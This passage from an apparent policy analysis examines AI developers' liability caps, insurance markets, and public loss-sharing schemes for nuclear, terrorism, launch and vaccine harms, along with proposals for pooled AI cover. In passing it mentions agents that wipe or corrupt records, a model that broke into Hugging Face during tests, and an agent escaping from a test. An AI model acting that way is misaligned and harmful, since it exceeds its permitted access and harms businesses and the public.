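Developers' standard contracts with business customers usually limit what the developer owes to roughly the fees the customer paid in the previous year. Suppose a company pays a developer $500,000 a year for an AI agent, and the agent wipes records that cost $20 million to replace. The company can recover at most $500,000 from the developer. If its own insurance excludes AI losses, it bears the other $19.5 million. It may then use similar terms to limit what it owes its own customers. CSIS describes the remaining risk as moving from developers to businesses and on to consumers.

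A liability cap leaves the customer with most of the loss, which gives it a reason to be careful, since it decides what the agent can access and whether to keep backups. A cap also limits what an insurer can lose on one contract, which removes one obstacle to insuring developers. But the customer cannot see how thoroughly the developer tested the model, and a developer that owes at most a year's fees has less to gain from more testing. The risk of losing customers may partly make up for this. Courts in some American states also refuse to enforce caps when the supplier was grossly negligent.

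A liability cap protects a developer much less when one fault harms many customers at once. If every business customer's losses reached its cap, the developer would owe about a year of its business revenue. Anthropic took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026 alone. Some of that comes from individual subscribers, and contracts differ, but the amount owed would still be many times larger than any policy on sale. Anthropic told investors that its "contractual protections and insurance may be insufficient", according to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*.

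Strangers harmed by a model have no contract with its developer, so no contractual cap limits their claims. Their own insurer may be the first to pay them. *When AI Goes Rogue* (2026), an analysis by the British law firm Stewarts, uses the Hugging Face break-in as an example. A typical cyber policy covers unauthorised access whether a person or a program carried it out, so the victim of an AI attack could probably claim for the clean-up and for lost business. The developer's own cyber policy would not automatically cover its liability for the attack. Its professional liability policy would generally pay only if the victim showed that the developer had done something wrong.

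An insurer that pays a victim can usually sue whoever caused the loss, so the developer might still end up paying with its own money. Otherwise the victim's insurer bears the cost and will recover it from all its clients through higher premiums.

### Whether insurers make their clients safer

Insurers can make clients more careful by charging less to those with better safeguards, inspecting them during the policy, requiring particular precautions as a condition of cover, and refusing clients who seem too risky. They can also refuse to pay a claim if the client broke the conditions. For example, an insurer could require an AI developer to run its dangerous tests on computers with no internet connection, send engineers to check, and reject a claim if an agent escaped because somebody had reconnected the computers.

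David Sacks, a venture capitalist on a White House task force on AI, has suggested that insurers could strengthen the voluntary safety accord of September 2026 by refusing cover. If executives ignored a safety problem that staff had reported internally, an insurer could in some circumstances deny the executives the cover that protects them from personal liability. This would give executives a strong reason to fix reported problems, but also a reason to discourage staff from reporting them. Courts create the same difficulty when they treat bad test results as evidence.

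Cyber insurance is the closest comparison, and its record is mixed. For years, insurers relied on long annual questionnaires in which companies described their own security. CSIS says the requirements in these forms came to determine companies' security practices, but the market never built a way to verify clients' answers. The questionnaires probably spread good advice without showing insurers which companies had followed it.

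Trout argues that cyber insurers have recently improved. They now scan clients' systems continuously for weaknesses, helped by the large cloud companies that already hold much of the information. They have also agreed to require some basic protections, such as two-factor authentication. He adds that cyber insurance is profitable, since claims take up a well-controlled share of premiums. This is good evidence that insurers can set prices for the market as a whole, but not that clients suffer fewer attacks, because an insurer can also become profitable by raising its prices or covering less.

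The same history leads Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, who study insurance and cybersecurity, to doubt that insurers will price AI safety risks in a way that encourages companies to reduce them. Trout's 2025 article collects the evidence that sceptics cite from other industries, where some insurers underpriced risks to win customers, failed to coordinate with one another, or encouraged clients to tick boxes and hide information. Competition explains much of this. An insurer that demands expensive precautions may lose the client to one that doesn't, and an insurer that pays for safety research has to share the benefits with its rivals.

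Those who think insurers make industries safer point to American factories. After states made employers responsible for workplace injuries in the 1910s, insurers sent in inspectors and safety engineers, and injury rates fell by 50 per cent between 1926 and 1945. Factories, machines and labour laws also changed over those years, so insurers' work explains only part of the drop in injuries. The fall in leaks from Michigan's fuel tanks is stronger evidence, though tanks are easier to inspect than AI models.

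The two sides agree on more than their articles suggest. Trout accepts that insurance makes companies less careful unless something corrects for it, and that the market will not produce good results without help from governments. He reports that even the sceptics think a dedicated, independent insurer with enough power over its clients can work, as in nuclear energy. The two sides still disagree about whether ordinary insurers competing for AI companies' business would make those companies safer. No study has yet measured the effect of those insurers on a frontier developer, and with coverage limits of $50 million, they have little reason to try to make one safer.

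### Compulsory insurance for a few developers

In his December 2025 article, Trout proposes to change those conditions by law. He argues that insurers can improve safety most where companies are otherwise least careful, namely in preventing catastrophes that harm outsiders. He therefore wants Congress or another legislature to require a few major developers to carry insurance, for catastrophic risks only, and to bar them from using a captive to do so. Ideally they would all buy from one specialist insurer, such as a mutual owned by its policyholders. That insurer would have few clients to study and no competitor offering easier terms. It would also benefit whenever its safety research prevented an accident at any of them.

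Trout considers this better than a broad, shallow mandate, which would cover many companies but require only small policies. In the earlier example, an uninsured developer with $1 billion in assets ran only $20 million of tests. If the law makes it buy a $50 million policy, it still loses everything in a $10 billion accident, and it still runs only $20 million of tests even if the premium matches its risk exactly. If it must insure the whole $10 billion at a premium that matches its risk, running the full set of tests becomes its cheapest option.

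That result requires the insurer to know how carefully the developer tests. A monopoly insurer could demand the information, but developers would have no other seller if it overcharged them. If the developers owned the insurer, they might be lenient with one another. Legislators might also treat compulsory insurance as a reason to delay safety rules, even for dangers too large for any insurer to cover.

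Trout's employer, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, could benefit from any mandate. He discloses this and says that the company did not pay for the research and that he finished it before he joined. The Centre for the Governance of AI and the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative supported the research. They do not sell insurance, but they work in a field that takes catastrophic AI risk seriously.

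The most immediate obstacle is that insurers sell too little cover. Trout thinks private insurers could cover $20 billion for one company, which is 67 times the highest figure reported for OpenAI's cover. If a legislature required that much while insurers offered only a few hundred million dollars, the mandate would stop frontier development. Trout suggests that the government could force insurers to sell the cover jointly if the industry does not set up a mutual insurer. Insurers forced to take this risk would charge high premiums and might ask the government to cover the largest losses.

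## How governments share nuclear, terrorism and space-launch losses

When American insurers have refused to cover large risks, Congress has promised public money, made a whole industry pay for one member's accident, or taxed a product to compensate the people it injures. Its schemes for nuclear plants, terrorism, rocket launches and vaccines are the main precedents for sharing AI losses that are too big for one company or insurer.

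### Nuclear plants

In the 1950s electricity companies were reluctant to build reactors because one accident could bankrupt them, and private insurers would cover only $60 million of damage. In 1957 Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act, which added a federal indemnity of $500 million and capped the combined liability of everyone involved at $560 million, the sum of the two.

The industry later took over the government's share. *The Price-Anderson Act* (Arceneaux, Archibald and colleagues, 2021), a report drafted for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), traces the change to a 1975 amendment that led to a system of retrospective premiums. Each reactor owner promised to pay up to $5 million per reactor if an accident anywhere in the country used up the private insurance. When the NRC licensed the 80th large reactor in November 1982, these promises reached $400 million. Together with $160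 million of private cover, they matched the original total of $560 million, and the federal indemnity for large reactors fell to zero. The indemnity still covers reactors below 100 megawatts.

The sums are now much larger. According to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*, each site must carry $500 million of private liability insurance, which cost a site with one reactor about $1.1 million in 2025. If an accident causes more damage than that insurance covers, all the country's large reactors split the excess equally, up to about $158 million each. The 95 reactors in the pool would together contribute up to about $15 billion. A court can then add a surcharge of up to 5 per cent, or $7.9 million per reactor.

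If an accident did $20 billion of damage, insurers would pay $500 million and reactor owners would pay about $15.8 billion, including the surcharge. Nobody would have a duty to pay the remaining $3.7 billion. Congress has committed to deciding whether more relief is needed, and in 1988 it made "full and prompt compensation" its goal, but victims cannot enforce that goal. The Fukushima accident in Japan did more than $200 billion of damage, of which the American arrangements would cover about 8 per cent.

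Victims might also have to wait for their money. Owners pay at most about $25 million per reactor a year, so the full contribution would take more than six years to collect. Once payments pass 15 per cent of the funds, a federal court must approve a plan for whose claims are paid first.

Dozens of companies may design, supply and run a nuclear plant, and victims could spend years working out which to sue. Many countries avoid this by making the operator alone legally liable, which lawyers call channelling. Price-Anderson gets a similar result through insurance. A victim may still sue the maker of a faulty valve, but the operator's cover pays for whoever is liable. All the claims go to federal court. If the NRC declares an accident an "extraordinary nuclear occurrence", operators also give up most of their legal defences, which makes them close to strictly liable.

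Channelling saves insurers from paying for one accident under several companies' policies, a risk that worries them with AI. But the valve maker pays nothing towards the public's losses, so it has less reason to be careful. People who live near a plant also depend entirely on the scheme, because ordinary American property and liability policies exclude nuclear accidents.

The scheme has paid for one serious accident, the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979. Insurers had $140 million available. Their adjusters advanced living expenses to families who had left the area and reimbursed more than 600 people and families for lost wages. By the time the last lawsuit ended in 2003, the insurers had spent about $71 million, including $29 million on expenses rather than claims. Private insurance covered the accident, which is still the country's largest nuclear accident, so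 reactor owners have never had to pay a retrospective premium.

Between 1957 and 2018, nuclear insurers paid about $522 million on 243 alleged incidents, some of it under policies that the Act did not require. The record shows that the first layer works for moderate losses, but it provides little evidence about whether the owners of 95 reactors would promptly pay $15 billion, particularly if the accident had also led the government to shut their plants.

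Price-Anderson does not cover damage to the plant itself. Cleaning up Three Mile Island took about 12 years and cost $973 million, over 13 times what the insurers paid for liability claims and legal costs. The NRC responded by requiring each site to hold at least $1.06 billion of property insurance, so that an owner in financial trouble can still make a damaged reactor safe.

### How reactor owners came to police one another

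Retrospective premiums give the operator that causes an accident very little extra reason to avoid it. The Congressional Research Service (2025) notes that operators pay the same assessment for every reactor above the size threshold. Suppose an accident at a company's only reactor does $10 billion of damage. The insurers pay the first $500 million, and operators owe $100 million per reactor towards the rest. The company at fault therefore bears 1 per cent of the loss, the same as any other company with one reactor. In the earlier example, an AI developer that bore only $100 million of a $10 billion loss would run no tests.

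Two things offset this. An operator that ruins its reactor loses a very valuable asset, and it can lose its licence for careless conduct even if nobody is harmed. The NRC keeps resident inspectors at every plant and can order a reactor to close. The other owners also have a reason to intervene because they would together pay $9.4 billion for the accident. But each would gain only about 1 per cent of what its own inspections saved, so it has an incentive to rely on the others' inspections.

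After Three Mile Island, operators solved that problem by founding and jointly funding the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. Its teams, which include staff borrowed from other operators, inspect and grade each plant. The institute keeps the grades from the public but shows them to the industry's chief executives, so a poorly run company is embarrassed in front of its peers. The grades also affect what plants pay Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, the mutual insurer that sells them property cover.

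The institute has some power over companies that ignore it. In 1987 the NRC shut the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania after learning that control-room staff had been sleeping on duty. The institute told the owner that the company's management was to blame, and its top executives soon left. Joseph Rees, a political scientist, described this system in a 1994 book titled *Hostages of Each Other*, referring to the operators.

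Shared liability probably strengthened a motive for safety that the Three Mile Island accident had created. Owners had already promised to pay for one another's accidents before then, but they founded the institute only afterward. The sums were small at the time, at $5 million per reactor. They are now about six times larger after inflation, but a company could still lose far more if an accident elsewhere turned the public against nuclear power. Serious safety events at American reactors have become much rarer since the late 1980s, but the pool is not the only possible cause. The NRC also tightened its rules, and deregulated electricity markets rewarded plants that ran without interruption.

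American Nuclear Insurers, the pool of private companies that writes all the plants' liability policies, also sends engineers to inspect the plants. Trout's *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* draws on this history to argue that insurers facing rare but enormous losses will model the causes of accidents, monitor their clients and lobby for stricter regulation. The nuclear pool has few clients and no competitors, and Trout wants the same conditions for a single AI insurer.

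### Terrorism

Before September 2001, American commercial insurance policies generally covered terrorism because they did not exclude it, much as many policies now cover AI losses without mentioning them. The attacks of 11 September cost insurers about $59 billion in 2024 dollars, of which reinsurers repaid roughly two-thirds. Insurers and reinsurers then began to exclude terrorism, and Congress feared that property developers could not finance new buildings. The Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002 required insurers to offer terrorism coverage again and promised federal help with the largest losses.

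Businesses may decline terrorism cover, and insurers may set their own price for it, subject to state law. The terms must match the rest of the policy, so an insurer that excludes radioactive contamination from every cause can exclude it for terrorism too.

The U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Report on the Effectiveness of the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program* (2026) describes how the federal government would share insurers' losses. After an attack, the Treasury Secretary consults the Attorney General and the Secretary of Homeland Security and decides whether to certify it as an act of terrorism. To be certified, the attack must have caused at least $5 million in insured losses and aimed to coerce the American public or government. The government pays nothing unless certified attacks cost the industry more than $200 million in a year. Each insurer then pays a deductible equal to 20 per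 cent of its previous year's premiums for the kinds of insurance the programme covers. The government pays 80 per cent of the insurer's losses above the deductible, and the insurer pays the rest.

For example, an insurer that collected $2 billion in eligible premiums has a deductible of $400 million. If an attack leads to $3 billion in claims against it, the insurer pays the $400 million plus a fifth of the remaining $2.6 billion, or $920 million altogether. The government pays the other $2.08 billion.

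The Treasury must then recover some or all of the government's money if the losses that insurers bear themselves fall below a threshold, which is $58.7 billion for 2026. It has to collect 140 per cent of the amount it must recover. In the example, that would be $2.9 billion if no other insurer had claims. Insurers would collect this through a surcharge on every eligible commercial policy, including those of customers who had declined terrorism cover. For an attack of this size, federal support is therefore more like a loan that businesses repay than a gift from taxpayers. After a much larger attack, the Treasury Secretary could decide whether to recover the money.

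The programme caps combined public and private payments at $100 billion a year. The government may not pay for losses above the cap, and insurers that have paid their deductibles owe nothing for them. The Treasury would notify Congress and divide the available money among claimants in proportion to their losses, and policyholders would bear the rest unless Congress passed a new law.

The US Terrorism Risk Insurance Program (TRIP) has never been tested. The *2026 TRIP Effectiveness Report* (2026), which the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, submitted to the Treasury, notes that the government has never certified an attack. It did not certify the 2013 Boston Marathon bombing. Insurers have collected about $64 billion for terrorism cover since 2003, and the government charges them nothing in advance for its share of the risk.

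The programme has restored cover well. Treasury finds terrorism insurance generally available and affordable, though slightly fewer businesses have bought it recently. Insurers would also now bear most of the insured losses. Eligible premiums came to $327 billion in 2025, so if one year's attacks exhausted every insurer's deductible, insurers would pay about $65 billion before receiving any federal money. Their share was much lower in 2002, and Congress has raised it in stages as the market recovered.

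The Act does not require businesses to protect their buildings to get cover. Such a requirement matters less here than it would for AI developers, because businesses do not cause the attacks on them, and the police and intelligence services do most to prevent those attacks. The insurer's deductible and its 20 per cent share give it some reason to reward good security, but there have been too few attacks to show whether insurers do so effectively.

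In *Addressing Growing Protection Gaps through Better Public-Private Insurance Programmes*, written for the insurance industry's Geneva Association, Schernberg (2026) compares 14 such schemes. She credits the terrorism programme with bringing insurers back, but finds that these schemes have too often absorbed losses without reducing risk. Some have made matters worse, such as subsidised flood insurance in Britain and the United States, which has hidden the danger from property owners and helped to sustain building on land that floods. Insurers have a commercial interest in limiting the state's role, but her criticism of flat prices is consistent with the evidence from Michigan's fuel tanks.

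The terrorism programme expires on 31 December 2027. The House voted 373 to 15 in June 2026 to renew it, according to the American Public Power Association, a utilities' trade body that supports the bill. IA Magazine's *House Passes Terrorism Insurance Reauthorization* reports that the bill would extend the programme by seven years and raise the minimum loss for certification from $5 million to $10 million. A Senate proposal, offered as an amendment to the annual defence bill, would also extend the programme by seven years but leave its terms unchanged.

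### Rocket launches

A rocket that veers off course can hit a town or another country. Under international treaties, the United States government is liable to other countries for damage from launches on its territory, even when a private company runs them. Congress considered both this liability and the growth of the industry when it set up a scheme in 1988 to share losses with launch companies.

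The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) estimates the "maximum probable loss" for each proposed launch, which its rules define as the largest loss to the public that has at least a one in ten million chance of happening. The company must insure itself for that amount or show that it could pay. The required cover rises with the danger, so a large new rocket that flies near a city needs more than a small one launched over open ocean. Occupational Health & Safety's *Commercial Space Launch Indemnification Outdated* (2012) put the average at about $99 million per launch. The U.S. Code's *Acquiring United States Government property and services* and the sections that follow it limit the requirement to $500 million, or to the most insurance available on the world market at a reasonable cost if that is less.

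The policy must also protect the company's contractors, its customers and the government. All these parties waive claims against one another for damage to their own property or injuries to their own staff. As with nuclear channelling, one policy covers everyone, which avoids lawsuits between companies that worked on the same launch.

Above the required insurance, the government may pay up to $1.5 billion in 1989 prices. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, put this at $3.1 billion in 2017, and inflation has since raised it to roughly $4 billion. Congress would have to appropriate the money, before or after the accident, and the government will not pay for harm that results from the company's wilful misconduct.

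If the damage exceeds the federal layer, the launch company is liable for the rest, as Cackley, a GAO official, explained in testimony to Congress. It can buy extra insurance for this but does not have to. Unlike a nuclear operator, whose liability the Price-Anderson Act limits, a launch company has unlimited liability for the worst accidents. In practice, a small company would go bankrupt, and its victims would bear the loss.

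By 2012 no claim had exceeded a company's private insurance, so the government had paid nothing, and no such claim appears to have arisen since. This is expected under the FAA's definition. American companies launched 154 rockets in 2024, and at that rate a loss above the required insurance should happen less than once in 60,000 years if the estimates are right.

How losses are split therefore depends on the estimates. If the FAA sets a company's maximum probable loss too low, the company buys too little insurance and taxpayers may have to cover the difference. If it sets the figure too high, the company pays for insurance it does not need. Congress told the FAA in 2015 to review its method with both errors in mind, and GAO's *Commercial Space Launch Insurance* (2018) found that the agency had not fully done so. The government's early estimate of how often reactors would have accidents proved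 far too optimistic, which is a reason to be cautious about such estimates.

The safety conditions come from the launch licence. The FAA must review a company's safety organisation and flight plans before it grants a licence, according to Congressional Research Service's *Commercial Space Launch and Reentry Regulations* (2025). The agency can suspend a licence or fine a company up to $100,000 for each day of a violation. In 2024 it proposed fines of $633,009 against SpaceX over two launches. That is a small amount for SpaceX, so the threat of grounding its rockets probably matters more. The FAA also has a legal duty to promote the industry, which may make it reluctant to ground anyone for long.

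No study appears to have isolated how the indemnity affects the care launch companies take. The effect is probably slight, because a failed launch destroys the company's own rocket and drives customers to its rivals long before claims reach the layer the government covers.

Congress wrote the indemnity as a temporary measure and has renewed it repeatedly. SpaceNews reported in December 2024 that the final version of that year's defence bill, now law, extended it from September 2025 to September 2028. Launch companies say they need the cover to compete with foreign rivals, since China, France and Russia put no limit on the losses they promise to pay for. GAO concluded in 2012 that private insurers could take over some of the federal government's share, but Congress has not changed the split.

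### Vaccines

Congress designed its vaccine scheme for a different problem, which is that a properly made vaccine can still injure a few of the people who receive it. By the mid-1980s, families were filing more than 200 lawsuits a year against the makers of the vaccine for diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough. Two of the three American makers left the market, and the remaining one estimated its possible liability at 200 times its annual sales of the vaccine.

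The National Childhood Vaccine Injury Act of 1986 set up a no-fault fund, so an injured person does not have to prove that anyone was careless. The money comes from a tax of 75 cents for each disease that a dose prevents, so a dose against measles, mumps and rubella is taxed $2.25. Manufacturers pay the tax, but the people and insurers who buy vaccines bear most of it through higher prices.

A claimant files a petition against the federal health department in a special court. If the injury appears in an official table and began within the time listed there, the court presumes that the vaccine caused it unless the government can show another cause. Other claimants have to prove the link themselves. The fund pays for medical care and lost earnings, up to $250,000 for pain and suffering, and up to $250,000 for a death. It usually pays the claimant's lawyer even if the claim fails.

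Claimants have to use the scheme before they can sue a manufacturer. They may reject its decision and go to court, but the Supreme Court ruled in *Bruesewitz v. Wyeth* (2011) that they cannot argue that the vaccine should have had a safer design. They can still sue over faulty manufacture or inadequate warnings.

The vaccine scheme is the only one of the four that pays out routinely. By 2025 it had awarded more than $5 billion to about 12,000 people. That total overstates the harm vaccines are known to have done, because the government settled roughly 60 per cent of the cases without concluding that a vaccine was responsible. The fund held several billion dollars, ample for a steady flow of individual injuries, but the scheme has no separate layer for catastrophes. A faulty vaccine that hurt hundreds of thousands of people at once could empty the fund, and Congress would have to find more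 money.

Every maker pays the same 75 cents whatever its safety record, so the tax does nothing to encourage care. Justice Sonia Sotomayor argued in her dissent in the 2011 case that the ruling removed the makers' legal incentive to improve their designs. The majority replied that federal regulators and the compensation scheme already dealt with design.

Some of the Act's other rules may compensate for this. Doctors and manufacturers must report certain injuries to the government, which collects the reports in a national database. In 1999 these reports helped reveal that a new rotavirus vaccine could cause a dangerous bowel obstruction in infants, and its maker withdrew it little more than a year after it went on sale. That success depended on doctors who noticed the injuries and had no reason to hide them. In the launch and nuclear schemes, by contrast, the company that would pay for an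 accident holds most of the evidence about near-accidents.

### The four schemes compared

| | Nuclear plants | Terrorism | Rocket launches | Vaccines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays first | Private insurers, up to $500 million per site | Each insurer, up to 20% of its yearly eligible premiums | The launch company's insurer, up to the maximum probable loss | The fund, from a tax on each dose |
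| Who pays for larger losses | All large reactors' owners, about $15.8 billion in total | The government pays 80% and the insurer 20%, and commercial policyholders may repay the government | The government, up to about $4 billion, if Congress appropriates it | The fund |
| What happens above the top | Congress decides whether to help | Policyholders bear losses above $100 billion a year, unless Congress acts | The launch company is liable again | No overall ceiling, but Congress must act if the fund runs out |
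| Safety conditions | NRC licence and resident inspectors | None for the insured business | FAA licence and safety review | Regulators' approval and reporting of injuries |
| Effect on care | Owners inspect one another, though other causes also improved safety | Unknown, and insured businesses rarely control the risk | Probably slight | The flat tax gives makers no reason to improve |
| Paid so far | About $522 million by 2018, all from private insurers | Nothing from the government | Nothing from the government, as far as is known | More than $5 billion |
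| Expiry | 31 December 2065 | 31 December 2027 | September 2028 | None |

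## Proposals for pooled and public cover of AI losses

The largest AI insurance policy that journalists have reported for a frontier developer pays up to $300 million, and a serious accident could cost a hundred times as much. Lawyers, insurance specialists and policy researchers have proposed several ways to cover the difference. The proposals differ in who pays, what event triggers payment and what safety conditions developers must meet.

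| Proposal | Who pays | Trigger | Safety conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual insurer | Frontier developers, who own it | A loss at a member company that the policy covers | Common standards and peer review of incidents |
| Catastrophe bonds | Investors, in return for yearly payments from the developer | A court award, a measurable event, or industry losses above a set amount | Outside audits, with higher payments from less safe developers |
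| Exclusive liability with compulsory insurance | The developer's insurer, up to a legal limit | An event that causes, or easily could have caused, catastrophic losses | Whatever the insurer requires |
| Government-backed insurance | Policyholders, with the government behind them | Harm from AI products such as medical tools and self-driving cars | Oversight as part of the scheme |
| Layered backstop | The developer, then all developers, then the government | An event that a named official certifies as an AI catastrophe | Private money at risk first, with licensed verifiers as a separate measure |
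| China's guidelines | Insurers, with a risk reserve to support them | Claims under policies for priority technologies | None that CSIS mentions |

Some of the people behind these proposals sell insurance. Cristian Trout, Rune Kvist and Rajiv Dattani, who want developers to form a mutual, work for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which certifies AI agents and, according to CSIS, insures them for up to $50 million per client. Fortune (2025) reported Kvist's forecast of a $500 billion market for such cover. AIUC staff also led *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), which proposes the layered backstop. Its 37 authors, not all of whom endorse every claim, include employees of the insurers QBE and Generali and the brokers Aon and Tysers, as well as researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI, which the scheme would protect.

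CSIS does not sell insurance, but it takes the figures for its proposed backstop from the AIUC-led report. Fathom paid for the CSIS paper, and a Fathom employee helped write the AIUC-led report. Agreement between the two papers is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between two independent teams.

### A mutual owned by the developers

A mutual insurer shares any surplus with its members and can often collect retrospective premiums from them if claims exceed its reserves. The oldest American mutual is the Philadelphia Contributionship, which Benjamin Franklin founded in 1752 to insure houses against fire. Trout, Dattani and Kvist, in *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, credit it with encouraging people to build in brick, spreading fire-prevention practices and improving firefighters' equipment.

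In September 2026, Trout, Kvist and Dattani proposed a similar body for frontier AI in *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk*. They argue that lawsuits manage the risk poorly because courts are slow and lack expertise, and most cases end in settlements that lawyers draft without an expert investigation of what went wrong. Because the developers' own money would be at stake, a mutual would have a reason to enforce safety standards, review members' incidents and pay for shared safety research. After a case like the Hugging Face break-in, for example, it could send investigators to OpenAI and then change the rules for every member.

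The mutual would need a suitable standard to enforce. AIUC requires its own clients to meet a standard called AIUC-1, which it updates every quarter and which includes tests that an agent must pass. The mutual could not adopt AIUC-1 unchanged, because it is for businesses that build or use AI agents and has no controls for the companies that supply the underlying models.

Adverse selection is another difficulty, because careful developers may decline to join a mutual while careless ones are keen to. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) describes a legal rule that would address this by making frontier developers share liability for damages that the company at fault cannot pay. Each developer could then have to pay for its rivals' accidents whether or not it joined a mutual, so it might prefer to join one that could inspect those rivals. Many of the largest American law firms already insure themselves through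 mutuals even though they compete for clients.

The law firms are an encouraging example of cooperation, but their problem is easier because they make professional mistakes often enough for a mutual to learn which firms are risky, and one firm's mistake rarely threatens the others. Shared liability also raises the question of which companies count as frontier developers. If the law leaves out a reckless newcomer, that company's victims get no help from the others, but if it includes every newcomer, the established companies have to pay for firms they know little about.

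### Catastrophe bonds

Insurers use catastrophe bonds to pass the cost of hurricanes and earthquakes to investors. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026), a commentary in an online magazine, applies the idea to AI. A developer sets up a separate legal entity, which sells bonds to investors and keeps their money in safe assets. The developer pays the investors a yearly sum, called the coupon. If the bond's trigger event happens, the entity uses some or all of the investors' money to pay for the damage, and they lose the amount used. If the bond's term ends without a trigger event, they get their money back.

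The money is therefore available before an accident, whereas a mutual that relies on retrospective premiums has to collect from its members afterwards. Investors also bring money from outside the AI industry.

This protection would be expensive. AI Frontiers assumes that investors would expect to lose 2 per cent of their money a year and would demand a coupon of 10 to 14 per cent because the risk is so uncertain. A developer would therefore pay $5 to $7 for each dollar it could expect to get back. Five developers each spending about $10 million a year could together support bonds worth $350 million to $500 million, not much more than the highest figure reported for OpenAI's policy alone. The commentary suggests the market could reach $3 billion to $5 billion within years if governments required such cover and investors came to trust it.

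To encourage care, part of the coupon would depend on a Catastrophic Risk Index, an independent score of each developer's safety. The effect would be small at first. If the five developers shared $500 million of bonds equally and a poor score added four percentage points to the coupon (an invented figure), the least safe developer would pay $4 million a year more than the safest. That is far less than the $40 million cost of the last set of tests in the earlier example. With $5 billion of bonds, the difference would be $40 million a year.

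AI Frontiers suggests building the index from the work of evaluators such as METR, and compares it to credit ratings. If developers choose and pay whoever compiles the index, it could be too lenient, as credit ratings were before the 2008 financial crisis.

Investors would also worry about timing, because a serious AI accident would probably make AI companies' shares fall just as the bondholders lost their money, whereas a hurricane has little effect on share prices. AI Frontiers suggests that investors could offset this by betting against technology shares. It adds that if nobody bought the bonds at a plausible price, the risk might be greater than developers or regulators assume. But investors might also stay away because they did not understand the trigger.

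### Strict, limited and exclusive liability

In *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, Trout proposes special rules for "Critical AI Occurrences", events that caused or easily could have caused catastrophic losses. Only the developer would be liable to victims, and its liability would be strict and capped by law. The law would also require developers to insure this liability.

Suppose a software company builds an agent on a developer's model, a bank uses the agent, and the agent corrupts payment records at hundreds of other banks. Under ordinary law, the victims might sue the developer, the software company and the first bank, and several insurers might have to pay for the same accident. Under Trout's rules, if the event counted as critical, the victims would claim only from the developer, and the developer's insurer would know the most it could owe.

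The nuclear industry inspired this arrangement, but there the operator of a plant is responsible for the public's losses and suppliers are protected. Trout would instead make the supplier of the model responsible. The first bank would owe the other banks nothing, even though it decides which systems the agent can reach. The nuclear comparison works much better when a model causes harm during the developer's own tests, as at Hugging Face, because the developer is then operating the model.

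The limit would affect rich and poor developers differently. Suppose it were $20 billion and an accident did $35 billion of damage. A developer with $1 billion of assets and no insurance could pay its victims only $1 billion. Compulsory insurance up to the limit would raise that to $20 billion. A developer as large as Alphabet could probably have paid all $35 billion, so the limit would cost the victims $15 billion unless someone else paid. Trout suggests in a companion paper that the government insure losses too large for private insurers to cover, in return for a fee that rises with the developer's risk.

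### Government behind private insurance

Henson's *Government-Backed Insurance for Artificial Intelligence Technologies* also starts from the nuclear precedent but applies it more widely, proposing government-backed cover, with its own pricing model, for AI in areas such as health care and transport. That would help people injured by medical tools or self-driving cars. But insurers can already learn from frequent accidents of this kind, and CSIS reports that ordinary policies still generally cover physical injuries from defective AI. The case for public money is stronger when one failure harms thousands of people or businesses at once.

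The other designs divide a loss into layers. *Reinsuring AI* (Stetler, 2025) proposes compulsory private insurance for developers, an industry pool for recurring losses short of a catastrophe, and federal reinsurance for the worst events. Under the design by Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, as CSIS describes it, the private retention would be about $500 million, and the industry's pool would pay up to the low tens of billions before the government paid anything. Stetler's pool covers routine claims, so taxpayers would start paying much sooner in a disaster than under that design.

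Trout, Koyejo and colleagues also advise ordinary insurers to exclude, for now, losses from the failure of an AI model's supplier. This is sensible, because over 80 per cent of deployments depend on three suppliers and no ordinary insurer could afford a failure at one of them. The advice also suits the insurers among the authors, who would keep the smaller and more predictable risks and leave the rest to developers and the government.

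CSIS proposes introducing the backstop in stages. The federal standards agency, NIST, would first create a database of AI incidents. It would collect reports of routine incidents through a system modeled on aviation's, which receives tens of thousands of confidential reports a year from pilots and air traffic controllers. Companies would have to report severe incidents in health care and critical infrastructure. State insurance regulators would then map the losses that businesses cannot insure. Congress would use this information to decide whether the country needs a backstop and, if so, how large it should be.

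The AI Frontiers commentary *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* proposes adapting the federal terrorism insurance programme instead. CSIS objects that this programme works as a subsidy and encourages carelessness, and prefers the nuclear arrangement, in which the industry pays first. This is not entirely consistent with the same CSIS paper's call for a backstop in the style of the terrorism programme. The existing programme already applies to cyberattacks that the Treasury certifies as terrorism, so it might cover an attack that terrorists carried out with AI. It would not cover losses caused by an agent that escaped from a test, because it applies only to acts that aim to coerce the public or the government.

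### China's guidelines

On 2 March 2026, four Chinese government bodies, including the technology ministry and the financial regulator, issued 20 guidelines on insurance for science and technology. CSIS reports that the guidelines make AI a priority, alongside fields such as quantum technology and nuclear fusion, and call for a national system of risk reserves to support specialised policies. Pilot schemes will start in three regions: the Beijing area, the Yangtze River Delta and the Greater Bay Area in the south.

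The aim is to speed up the use of new technology. According to CSIS, the state-controlled insurer PICC already sells cover for AI-generated content that infringes copyright, misuses someone's likeness or damages a reputation. These are ordinary commercial claims, whereas the American proposals address catastrophes. CSIS does not say how large the reserve is or who pays into it. It reports that premiums for all technology insurance grew by about 44 per cent in 2025, compared with 7.4 per cent for the whole industry, but advises caution about Chinese insurance statistics.

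If the reserve covers losses at a price unrelated to risk, it will weaken the incentive to take care, as Michigan's fuel tank fund did. Chinese regulators could offset this with safety rules. CSIS uses the Chinese example to urge Washington to act but does not recommend copying it, because the Chinese state controls the major insurers and companies in China face fewer lawsuits.

### One accident under the layered design

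The following illustrative figures assume that the developer pays the first $0.5 billion of a loss, five equal developers share the next $20 billion, and the government pays the rest.

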